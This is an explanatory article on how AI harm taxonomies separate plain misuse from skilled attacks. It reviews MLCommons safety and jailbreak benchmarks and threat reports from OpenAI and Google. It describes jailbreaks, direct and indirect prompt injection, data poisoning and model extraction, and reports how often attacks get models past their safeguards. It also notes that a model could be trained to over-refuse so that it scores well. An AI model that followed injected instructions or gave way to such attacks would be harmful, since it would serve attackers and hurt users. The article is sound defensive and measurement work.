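# Basic misuse and skilled adversarial attacks in the scope of AI harm taxonomies

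## What separates misuse from an attack on an AI system

An AI harm taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of hazard, harm or route to harm that a document recognises. Standards bodies, legislators, benchmark designers and AI companies write these lists to settle what they will test, forbid or report. Every list is also based on assumptions, stated or not, about the person who causes the harm. In many documents, that person simply asks a chatbot for harmful help. These documents leave out the skilled adversary, an attacker with the expertise, access or resources to adapt to a particular system's defences. A scope exclusion is an explicit statement that a document does not cover a class of actor, attack or harm.

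Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intentions, while an attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to disrupt, evade or compromise the system itself. Neither definition depends on the person's skill. People often contrast "basic misuse" with "sophisticated attack", which confuses two separate questions: whether the system is the tool or the target, and how skilled the person is.

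### One phishing campaign, four ways

Phishing means using deceptive messages or fake websites to trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive data. Suppose four people each want to run the same phishing campaign against a bank's customers, with help from the same commercial chatbot.

A novice types a plain request for a fraudulent email. Whether or not the model complies, the novice has not tampered with anything. A professional criminal never mentions fraud, asks for a translation and some routine debugging, and combines the results elsewhere. Another novice meets a refusal, finds a jailbreak that someone else wrote on a web forum, and pastes it in with the request. A jailbreak is user input crafted to get round a model's safety restrictions. Finally, an expert studies how one model refuses and reworks the attack until it gets past that model's defences.

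| | The AI system is the tool | The AI system is the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Low skill** | A novice asks plainly for a phishing email | A novice pastes in a published jailbreak |
| **High skill** | A professional criminal asks for ordinary coding help | An expert adapts an attack to one model's defences |

"Basic misuse" describes the top left cell and "sophisticated attack" describes the bottom right. Neither term covers the other two cells, although real cases fall into both.

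Skilled people who misuse an AI system without attacking it are well documented. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests for malicious code ChatGPT refused. The developer asked instead for innocuous building blocks and then, OpenAI believes, assembled them outside the platform. Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows. A test that counts refusals of openly harmful requests would miss this kind of misuse. OpenAI places a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could come from a criminal or from anybody else. It therefore looks for patterns in an account's behaviour instead of judging each message alone.

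Skill is also a matter of degree, which a two-row grid doesn't show. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of a real phishing campaign, Chinese-language operators used ChatGPT to write polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, and to help with routine code. OpenAI judged their development work to be that of a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor". They asked ChatGPT to carefully adjust tone and regional vocabulary, but left implausible contact details in the signature blocks. They gained fluency and speed, but OpenAI saw no sign that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. This is a finding about uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with the AI system than without it. The finding concerns the models of 2025, and OpenAI could not check what the operators did off its platform.

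In the top right cell, simple methods can defeat a system built to resist attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, researchers looked at 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. The attackers had used simple image edits and none of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. The case shows that an attack on an AI system need not be sophisticated, though the attackers may still have been skilled, since a capable criminal may well stop at the easiest method that works.

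The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international review of the science, reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts, even though models had become better at resisting malicious attacks over the year. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or account bans.

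The boundary between misuse and attack is less sharp than a table makes it look. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting a harmful task into smaller steps as a way around safeguards, alongside jailbreaks. On that reading, the malware developer who turned to harmless-looking fragments after a refusal was also evading a defence. A workable test is whether the user shaped the input to defeat a safeguard or asked for something the AI company would willingly supply to anyone. The malware developer's requests mostly pass as the latter, but the test depends on intent, which a single prompt seldom reveals.

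### Hazard, harm, risk and threat model

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the phishing case, the hazard is a model's response that supplies a convincing fraudulent email, and the harm is what then happens to people, such as the loss of their savings. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction between "AI hazards", which are potential dangers, and "AI incidents", which are actual harms. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds exposure. A benchmark that counts unsafe responses therefore measures hazards. Estimating risk would also require knowing how often people make such requests and what they manage to do with the answers.

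None of these terms describes how the harmful response was produced. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) therefore list hazards and attacks separately in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons. A hazard category describes the harmful outcome, such as violent crime or a privacy violation, and an attack category describes the mechanism an adversary uses to produce it. They call the two "complementary and orthogonal" because one mechanism can serve every hazard and one hazard can arise through many mechanisms. So a harm taxonomy can list every hazard and still cover only people who ask for harmful content directly, without using an attack.

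A threat model would settle the matter. It describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what knowledge, access and resources they have. Maple and colleagues give a compact one. Their adversary wants a response that the system would normally refuse, can send a single prompt and see the reply, and cannot see the model's weights or hidden instructions. Access limited to inputs and outputs is called black-box access. The threat model excludes attackers who adapt over several turns of conversation or have privileged access to the system.

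Threat models can also differ in where the bad intent lies. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents whose actions reach the physical world, uses three such models. In the first, the user has a legitimate goal but does not realise that the instruction will cause harm in the current surroundings, so the agent has to spot the danger. In the second, the user is malicious and the agent should refuse. In the third, the user and the user's instruction are both innocent, but an outsider who cannot talk to the agent has planted instructions in something it reads. A taxonomy that covers only "malicious users" misses this outsider, who is not a user of the system.

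### Attacks that go through the prompt, and attacks that do not

The outsider's method is prompt injection, in which instructions placed in a model's input override its intended task. Models are vulnerable to it because applications usually feed them trusted instructions and untrusted text through the same channel. In direct prompt injection the user supplies the overriding text, while in indirect prompt injection it arrives inside a web page, an email or a document. For example, if a bank employee's AI assistant reads incoming mail, an attacker can write a phishing message to mislead the assistant instead of the employee. The assistant is then the target, and the employee is a victim.

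Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and writers often use the terms loosely. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, jailbreaking usually means making a model violate its safety policies, and it can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Prompt injection can also serve aims unrelated to forbidden content, such as stealing data or misusing the tools a model controls.

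Other attacks need no forbidden request either. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as with the doctored phishing pages that the detector missed. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of a model's training data and so influences its later behaviour. Model extraction means working out details of a model's architecture or parameters, for instance by querying it. Weight theft means copying the learned parameters themselves, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's filters or account bans. Illicit distillation, which is closely related to extraction, means copying a system's abilities by training another model on its outputs without permission.

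In a quarterly threat report, Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat actors, which are well-resourced groups that pursue long campaigns, often for a state. Government-backed groups were using language models as tools, for tasks such as producing phishing lures quickly. The frequent attempts at model extraction came from private companies and researchers who wanted to clone proprietary technology. The report reflects one company's view of its own products, and Google may have missed some attacks. Still, this evidence suggests that excluding "sophisticated actors" from a document's scope would leave out quite different people than excluding "attacks on the model" would.

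### Why a jailbreak belongs on both sides

The grid puts the pasted jailbreak in the target column, although the novice who pastes it only wants a phishing email. The novice attacks the safeguard because it blocks that request and, once it fails, uses the model as a tool. Vassilev and colleagues account for this by listing "misuse enablement" as one of an attacker's possible goals.

Misuse can happen without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak without misuse. A professional criminal can misuse a model through plain requests, while a hobbyist may jailbreak one for fun and do nothing with the result. Maple and colleagues therefore test each request twice, once in its plain form and once rewritten as a jailbreak. The resilience gap is the fall in the rate of safe responses from the first condition to the second. A model may refuse nearly all plain requests and still have a wide gap, so a good score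 on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that breaking a model's guardrail is a security failure whatever the model then produces, because the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system. They were answering critics of jailbreak research, who objected that the standard demonstration, a request for help with building a bomb, produced answers too naive to endanger anybody. They concede that the damage from the jailbroken models of the time was moderate, but argue that the guardrail was worth studying on its own because the hazards would grow as models became more powerful. Events have since favoured that argument. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models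 would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Safety and security

Much of the confusion over which actors a document covers comes from differences between two research traditions, safety and security. According to Qi and colleagues, safety researchers try to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security researchers try to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Safety researchers have often assumed a non-adversarial threat model, in which harm comes from accidents, faults and unforeseen conditions, whereas security researchers assume that someone is trying to make things go wrong.

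Developers who train a model to refuse collect a large set of prohibited requests and adjust the model to lower its average loss, a measure of error, over that set. Security researchers want to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can cause. A failure that occurs by accident once in a million uses barely changes the average, but an attacker who controls the conditions can trigger it every time. Security researchers therefore tend to dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it. Qi and colleagues think this can undervalue refusal training and filters, which do reduce accidental harm, and they recommend judging such defences against each threat model separately.

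Institutions have made the same distinction. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded that work under another programme. Qi and colleagues counted 299 occurrences of "safety" in the technical report for Meta's Llama 2 model and five of "security", none of them about AI security. The distinction may also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company that installed no guardrails could be liable, whereas one that followed best practice might not be if users broke through its guardrails, because the attack could sever the causal link between the company's conduct and the harm.

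They call their own split between adversarial and non-adversarial a simplification, because casual users also send adversarial inputs, out of curiosity or for amusement. Their example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016. Anyone who pastes in a jailbreak to see what happens falls into this gray area, since they are hardly an adversary even though their input is adversarial.

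Writers disagree on where to draw the line between AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) divides the fields by intent, assigning unintended harms to safety and deliberate ones to security, with some misuse in each. Bad medical advice that a trusting user follows counts as safety misuse, and a prompt injection that defeats a filter counts as security misuse. A novice who plainly asks for a phishing email fits neither category well, because the novice has bad intent but exploits no weakness. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf objects to this kind of blurred vocabulary. She separates studies of what harm a model might do from tests of whether it can withstand adversarial inputs, and warns that borrowing either field's terms without its rigour can create false assurance.

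The glossary that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 classes malicious misuse as a safety problem, alongside malfunctions, and limits security to resisting technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. Under these definitions, a novice who simply asks a model for harmful help poses a safety problem, while someone who steals its weights poses a security problem. The glossary uses a third term, robustness, for a system's ability to withstand malicious users who try to make it act harmfully, which is what a jailbreak tests.

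## The MLCommons safety benchmark and its separate jailbreak test

MLCommons runs one benchmark for safety and another for resistance to jailbreaks. The safety benchmark, now called AILuminate, measures how chatbots respond to people who ask for harmful content more or less openly. The jailbreak benchmark measures how they respond when someone rewrites such requests to get round their safeguards. AILuminate's designers stated from the earliest draft that they had left skilled attackers out, and the later jailbreak benchmark has measured part of the effect of that omission. MLCommons numbers the two benchmarks separately, so each has a v0.5 and a v1.0, and they are easier to tell apart by date.

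### A malicious user with little skill

MLCommons, previously known for tests of computing speed, formed a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023, and the group published a draft benchmark in April 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines three "personas", or semi-fictional users, for the test prompts to represent. One is a typical adult who means no harm. The other two are a malicious adult and an adult at risk of self-harm, both of whom behave in a "technically non-sophisticated way".

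For the malicious user, that phrase means the person knows little about how to cause harm and so asks basic questions. The person also has minimal understanding of AI models and their weaknesses, and so never tries a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In the phishing example, only the novice who types a plain request fits this description. The definition excludes the expert who adapts an attack to one model, but also the professional criminal who asks for ordinary coding help and the novice who pastes in somebody else's jailbreak. Vidgen and colleagues list "sophisticated malicious users" among the personas for future work.

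The MLCommons working group produced 43,090 prompts by combining 725 sentence fragments with 32 templates, and nearly 37,000 of them represented the malicious user. All the prompts were short and unambiguous, without specialist vocabulary or tricks. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that this made them less relevant to sophisticated users. They also said they had not tested the models' security, such as whether an outsider could tamper with a model or extract confidential data.

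Vidgen and colleagues ran the draft benchmark on 13 openly available models, which they did not name. An automated judge, itself a language model, flagged 4.8% of the responses as unsafe. People who checked a sample disagreed with almost half of the judge's flags and found that 13% of the sampled responses it had passed were unsafe. Vidgen and colleagues told readers not to use the draft to assess any real system. They also cautioned that a good result shows only that the test found no weakness, and this caution applies to later versions too.

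### AILuminate's hazards, users and grades

The full release followed in December 2024. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of general-purpose chatbots across 12 hazard categories in three groups.

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| **Physical** | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| **Nonphysical** | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
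| **Contextual** | Specialised advice (electoral, financial, medical or legal); sexual content |

Contextual hazards are harmful in some settings and acceptable in others, so a company can leave them out of its own testing. For the crime categories, a response may describe a crime but not enable, encourage or endorse it. A request for a phishing email falls under nonviolent crimes, which include fraud, scams and hacking. The judge assesses the response and uses the prompt only as context. A model may repeat common knowledge, roughly what a search engine would return, but not turn scattered facts into a plan of action.

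AILuminate has 24,000 prompts. Half form a practice set for developers, and MLCommons keeps the other half confidential so that nobody can train a model on the official test. Within each hazard, the prompts represent two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. Naive users ask straightforwardly, while knowledgeable users have enough basic understanding of AI safety measures to present a request in a misleading context. The full release therefore includes users with a little skill, whom the April draft had excluded.

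The benchmark still excludes expert attackers. According to Ghosh and colleagues, neither persona represents a user who practises "complex prompt hacking in a responsive feedback loop". The feedback loop matters more than the complexity because an expert reads each refusal, changes the approach and tries again, which a fixed list of prompts cannot imitate, however clever the prompts are. Ghosh and colleagues write that an expert who used adaptive techniques against a specific model would achieve a "substantially higher unsafe rate" than the benchmark measures.

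They did not measure how much higher, but they describe a pilot study that gives some idea. The company PRISM Eval built a tool that revises its prompts step by step as it tests a model. In fewer than five steps, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78%. Methods that worked against one system were often less effective against another. The results were preliminary, and the sharp rise may not hold for every system, but they suggest that a fixed test could badly underestimate what an adaptive attacker can achieve. PRISM Eval concluded that measuring resistance to jailbreaks may require tests that adapt to each model.

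AILuminate reports its results as five grades. A model earns "Excellent" only if at most 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. Every other grade depends on a ratio:

*Relative score = the model's unsafe-response rate ÷ the reference system's unsafe-response rate*

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. A relative score of 0.5 or less is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". For example, if the reference gave unsafe responses 2% of the time, a model at 2.8% would be "Good" and a model at 6% would be "Poor".

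A company choosing a chatbot can use such a grade to compare how products handle naive and mildly evasive users, relative to a reference that will change over time. The grade does not measure how well a product would withstand an expert's attacks, and two products with the same grade could differ widely in how well they do so.

### Testing each request twice

MLCommons published a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) explain why they did not just add adversarial prompts to the safety test. They had observed that AI systems often handle resistance to attack separately from ordinary safety and can be strong in one without being strong in the other, so a single combined score would hide the difference.

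Their solution was the paired design behind the resilience gap. An automated judge labels a model's response to each plain request, called the seed prompt, as safe or unsafe, and the same judge then labels the response to the jailbroken version:

*Resilience gap = safe-response rate for plain requests − safe-response rate for the same requests under attack*

A model that responds safely to 90% of plain requests and 70% of attacked ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. Because the underlying requests, the judge and the grading stay the same, the gap should reflect the effect of the jailbreak. The gap alone does not measure safety, since a model that responds safely only 60% of the time in both conditions has a gap of zero.

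Some requests in the plain baseline condition already contain a little evasion, because Goel and colleagues took their 1,200 seed prompts from AILuminate's practice set, which includes prompts written for the knowledgeable user.

Across 39 text models, jailbreak attacks lowered the average rate of safe responses from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model scored worse under attack, and 35 received a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for safety, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. No model earned better than "Good" for jailbreak resistance. In a trial of five models that accept images as well as text, safe responses fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

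The fall was within six points of the average in 11 of the 12 hazard categories. The exception was sexual content, with a fall of 6.4 points. The results varied much more between attacks. All but one attack lowered the safety score of at least one model by more than 30 points, and all but one raised the score of at least one other. The benchmark gives every attack equal weight, so weak attacks reduce the average fall. A real attacker who knew which attack suited which model could skip the weak ones and do better than the average suggests, even without inventing a new attack.

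Goel and colleagues say that their scores do not assess risk. They point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so one could argue that any success rate above zero represents nearly the same level of risk. They present the gap as a way to find weaknesses and track improvement against known kinds of jailbreak.

The automated judge was also unreliable. On a set of 921 items, it passed 17.1% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe. Goel and colleagues chose it because the other candidates had a worse balance of these two errors, and they accepted extra false alarms to miss fewer unsafe responses. They considered its accuracy too low for a full release. They thought the grades were still meaningful because the same judge had scored the reference system, so some of its errors would cancel out.

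### Why hazards and attacks have separate lists

The 2025 draft grouped its attacks loosely, and the next stage of the project was to classify them properly. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they manipulate a model, into eight categories that contain 17 specific mechanisms. MLCommons stressed in its announcement that the taxonomy was groundwork and not a benchmark release.

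The new list of attacks is independent of AILuminate's list of 12 hazards. A phishing email falls under nonviolent crimes whichever attack produced it.

Many existing security taxonomies sort attacks only by the harm that results. This suits a company's risk register but causes problems in a test, because quite different methods end up under one label, such as "policy evasion". When a model fails, testers cannot tell from the label which defence broke or what the developer should fix. Some taxonomies also mix jailbreaks with data poisoning and flaws in the surrounding software, although each of these needs its own kind of test.

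It is also hard to know what a test has covered without a list of attack mechanisms. Informal collections contain too many well-publicized jailbreaks and too few others. If a model's score improves from one year to the next, the model may be more robust, or the testers may have changed the mix of attacks. Maple and colleagues therefore require each attack prompt to belong to exactly one category, so that different testers label it the same way and later editions can add mechanisms without reclassifying old ones.

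MLCommons released no scores with the taxonomy. It had not yet checked how reliable the automated judge was for each kind of attack, and an average error rate could hide poor performance on one of them. It argued that publishing results under those conditions could mislead people about how robust the models were.

### The October 2026 results

The first full jailbreak benchmark appeared in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They chose the eligible models with the most monthly downloads on Hugging Face, taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. Three have no more than 31 billion parameters, and five are larger. They excluded closed commercial models, partly because the terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing and partly because MLCommons wanted to control who could store its prompts.

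The test used 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Maple and colleagues left out specialised advice, where a response passes if it carries a disclaimer, because anyone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. From about 12,000 practice prompts, they kept those that at least two of 12 trial models had answered unsafely, and ranked them by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked clear, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite. This selection leaves safe responses for the attacks to overturn, but it also means that the baseline does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

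The judge gave each response two scores, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. A top mark on either normally makes the response unsafe, so a chatbot that condemned fraud and then supplied a usable phishing email would fail. Other researchers have used looser definitions, and some count an attack as successful whenever the model does not refuse. This is one reason Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers their attacks came from.

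The MLCommons jailbreak test used 12 attacks, but the analysis excluded one because the judge could not handle the responses to it. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

That average combines very different results for small and large models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. Since every model received the same prompts, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of them (Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. Maple and colleagues treat the contrast between small and large models as preliminary because they tested so few models.

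A negative gap could be good news or a flaw in the measurement, and Maple and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused.
- It may have misunderstood the rewritten request and given a harmless answer by accident.
- The judge may have overlooked harmful content in an unusual format.
- The settings used to generate responses may have affected the result.

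The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications. If a model is safe because it misunderstands an attack, a more capable successor may lose that protection. Recognition also has limits, because a developer can train a model to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak, including harmless requests. This would improve the model's score without making it better at spotting harmful requests. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

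The attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses most for the hazards where models had been safest. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, which had the highest baseline, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Under attack, the rates for all 11 hazards were between roughly 15% and 23%. The rate of unsafe responses to plain requests was therefore a poor predictor of the rate under attack. Hazards and attacks can be labeled independently, but the effect of the attacks depended heavily on the hazard.

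The rate of unsafe responses also varied by type of attack. It was about a third for the two most effective categories and between 12% and 15% for four others.

The judge remained a weak point. Maple and colleagues checked it against 859 responses labelled by people, and found that it labelled 16.4% of unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses unsafe. These error rates cannot apply to the main test, where the measured unsafe rate was 18.65% under attack. If the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses there, the measured rate would have been at least 37.9%, even if every response had been safe. The judge's error rates in the main test are therefore unknown. If they were the same in both conditions, they would shrink the measured gap and could not create one. But attacked responses are harder to judge, so the error rates probably differ, which could widen or narrow the measured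 gap.

It would be easy to read the two releases together as a sign that models had become much more robust in a year.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Text models** | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| **Seed prompts** | 1,200 across 12 hazards | 264 across 11 hazards |
| **Safe responses to plain requests** | 79.89% | 88.92% |
| **Safe responses under attack** | 60.07% | 81.35% |
| **Resilience gap** | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |
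| **Unsafe responses judged safe** | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| **Safe responses judged unsafe** | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Maple and colleagues warn against that reading. The two tests used different models, seed prompts, attacks and judges, and any of these could have changed the gap. The choice of models alone may account for much of the fall, since the three smaller models in 2026 had a mean gap close to the 2025 average. The paired design supports comparing a model's two conditions within one release, but not comparing releases that differ in all these ways.

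### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

A jailbreak benchmark can help attackers as well as developers, because it identifies weak models and effective attacks. Goel and colleagues (2025) did not name the models, the attacks, or the papers the attacks came from. They described the attacks privately to the systems' owners. This follows coordinated disclosure in computer security, where a researcher gives the owner a fixed period, typically 30 to 90 days, to fix a flaw before making it public.

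The 2026 release is more open. Maple and colleagues name the eight models and give each one's overall grades and resilience gap, but they publish results for each hazard and each attack category only as averages across all the models. They withhold the attacks' identities, the rewritten prompts, the code and the judge's detailed configuration, although auditors and trusted researchers can apply to see them. Secrecy also protects the test, because a developer who knew the exact attacks could train a model to resist only those.

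Since nobody can withdraw a published result, Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across models. For child sexual exploitation, however, MLCommons expects to release results for individual models once it can attach margins of error, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Developers received 14 days' notice of publication and could decline only if their licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, which none did.

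These rules make the results harder to check. One member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks, but outside readers cannot judge how closely the 11 attacks match what a capable attacker would try.

### The attackers who remain outside the test

The 2026 benchmark covers only single text prompts. It excludes attackers who adapt over several turns, data poisoning, and any attack that requires access to a model's weights or internal workings. It also excludes AI agents and other systems that use tools.

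Maple and colleagues explained several of these limits in their February methodology. Attacks over several turns are hard to label and to repeat under controlled conditions because they depend on how the conversation develops. Poisoning requires different assumptions about access and a different kind of test. Instructions hidden in outside documents involve several components, so an instruction's source can be unclear. The February paper also excludes attacks that work mainly by deceiving people, such as phishing. A request for a phishing email still counts as a hazard, but the test does not measure whether the email fools its recipients.

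The limit on access to weights is an awkward fit for these models because anyone can download all eight. Goel and colleagues had listed retraining a model on malicious data among the known ways to weaken its safeguards. An attacker with the weights would not need to get past a refusal through the prompt, so a small resilience gap offers little protection against them.

Even among single-prompt attacks, the benchmark does not represent what an expert would do. Maple and colleagues take all their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, though they did tune the settings by choosing the versions that worked best on three trial models. They then tried to exclude from the test any model used to create or tune an attack, because attacks optimised against a model would put it at an unfair disadvantage. One such model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was included by mistake,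 and they warn that its gap may be too large. The rule is sensible for comparing models fairly, but it necessarily excludes expert attacks, because an expert tunes an attack to its target.

The benchmark's test therefore most closely resembles a novice who copies jailbreaks from a forum and tries each one once. A persistent attacker would try again, and sophisticated attackers given ten attempts have got past safeguards about half the time. The 18.65% is best understood as the rate of unsafe responses under a particular set of known attacks, not as an upper limit on what a skilled adversary could achieve.

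MLCommons describes these boundaries as temporary. In 2024 it left sophisticated malicious users to future work, and in 2025 it said that later versions of AILuminate would represent experts. Maple and colleagues list four improvements for the next jailbreak release: a better judge, more human labelling, seeds from the confidential prompt set and wider coverage of the existing attack categories. Those categories all describe single prompts, and the list does not mention adaptive attackers.

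## Taxonomies of incidents and risks from Google DeepMind, CSET and MIT

MLCommons wrote its list of hazards to decide what to test, so it could leave skilled attackers for a later version. Researchers who classify incidents are less free to leave them out, because they start from reports of harm and need a category for each one. Google DeepMind, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a group at MIT have each published a taxonomy that covers both misuse and attacks on AI systems, regardless of the attacker's skill. Their incident counts include few attacks by skilled adversaries, but those counts come mostly from news reports, which are a poor source for such attacks.

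### Google DeepMind's 191 cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, analysed media reports of 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. They found cases with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and through keyword searches. Two of them read each report independently, and the team revised its categories as new patterns appeared. The data are more than two years old and cover the chatbots and image generators of that time.

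Their taxonomy counts both attacks on AI systems and harmful use of them as "misuse", and distinguishes the two within that category. The term also covers conduct that breaks no company's rules, such as when two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press the US Congress for action on gun violence. It excludes accidents and malfunctions because nobody intended them.

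Ten of the tactics exploit a system's capabilities. Five of these involve realistic depictions of people: impersonating someone, altering a person's likeness, running fake personas, making sexual images of adults without their consent, and making child sexual abuse material. Another three involve fabricated evidence, copies of protected works and counterfeits. The last two concern how people use the output, to spread content in bulk or to tailor it to a target. The phishing email belongs under tailoring, where Marchal and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, which can write effective phishing messages.

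The other tactics exploit a weakness in the system itself. Marchal and colleagues recorded how often each one appeared and for what purpose:

| Tactic | What the person does | Research or testing | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection** | Overrides the model's instructions through its input | 11 | 0 |
| **Jailbreaking** | Gets round or removes the model's restrictions | 4 | 0 |
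| **Data poisoning** | Corrupts the data that a model learns from | 3 | 1 |
| **Data exfiltration** | Obtains the training data | 3 | 0 |
| **Adversarial input** | Makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong | 2 | 0 |
| **Privacy compromise** | Reveals private information from the training data | 2 | 0 |
| **Model diversion** | Repurposes a model in a way its developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
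| **Steganography** | Hides messages in a model's output | 1 | 0 |
| **Model extraction** | Obtains a model's parameters or design | 1 | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten cases exploited a system's capabilities. The proportion is similar for individual tactics, with 219 instances of exploitation and 30 of compromise. But 28 of those 30 were research demonstrations or tests, so the compromise figures overstate how often people attacked AI systems outside research and testing.

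Marchal and colleagues found two compromises of AI systems outside research, neither involving a criminal gang or a hostile state. One was Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures to damage any model that trains on them. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot that generates uncensored content.

One of the examples of prompt injection is a simple rewording that got ChatGPT to list problematic websites. In MLCommons's terms, this would be an easy jailbreak.

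Marchal and colleagues conclude that most cases involved easily accessible capabilities that required minimal technical expertise, rather than sophisticated attacks on AI systems. The most common goals were influencing public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%), while cyberattacks accounted for about 1%. Low-tech methods could still do great damage. In one case, scammers used AI to imitate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker transferred $25 million to them.

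The finding about expertise concerns only the techniques that people used on the AI system, so the scammers may still have been experienced criminals.

### CSET's six routes to harm

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses collected since 2020.

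| Mechanism | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm by design** | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create nude images of people without their consent |
| **AI misuse** | Someone uses a system for harm against its developer's intentions | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| **Attacks on AI systems** | A cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully or fail to act | Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards to produce violent content |
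| **AI failures** | A system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | A faulty algorithm in Arkansas cut the home care of people with disabilities |
| **Failures of human oversight** | The people supervising a system do not catch its mistakes | Voice software flagged 97% of a set of English tests as suspicious, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those invalid |
| **Integration harm** | A system works as intended but does harm in its setting | A Starbucks scheduling tool gave staff unpredictable hours |

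CSET researchers had traced the chain of events from a system's deployment to the harm in more than 200 incidents, and Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in those chains. The incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began, so Hoffmann sorted a new random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still fitted.

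AI failures contributed to 89 incidents in that sample, more than any other mechanism. Harm by design and misuse were also common, but in 48 incidents Hoffmann could not determine which of the two had occurred. Outsiders seldom know which model a harmful app uses, so a "nudify" service might be a purpose-built system or a general image generator that someone has misused. Any total for misuse is therefore very uncertain. Hoffmann classified most incidents as unintentional, partly because of a decision to treat borderline cases that way unless there was evidence of intent.

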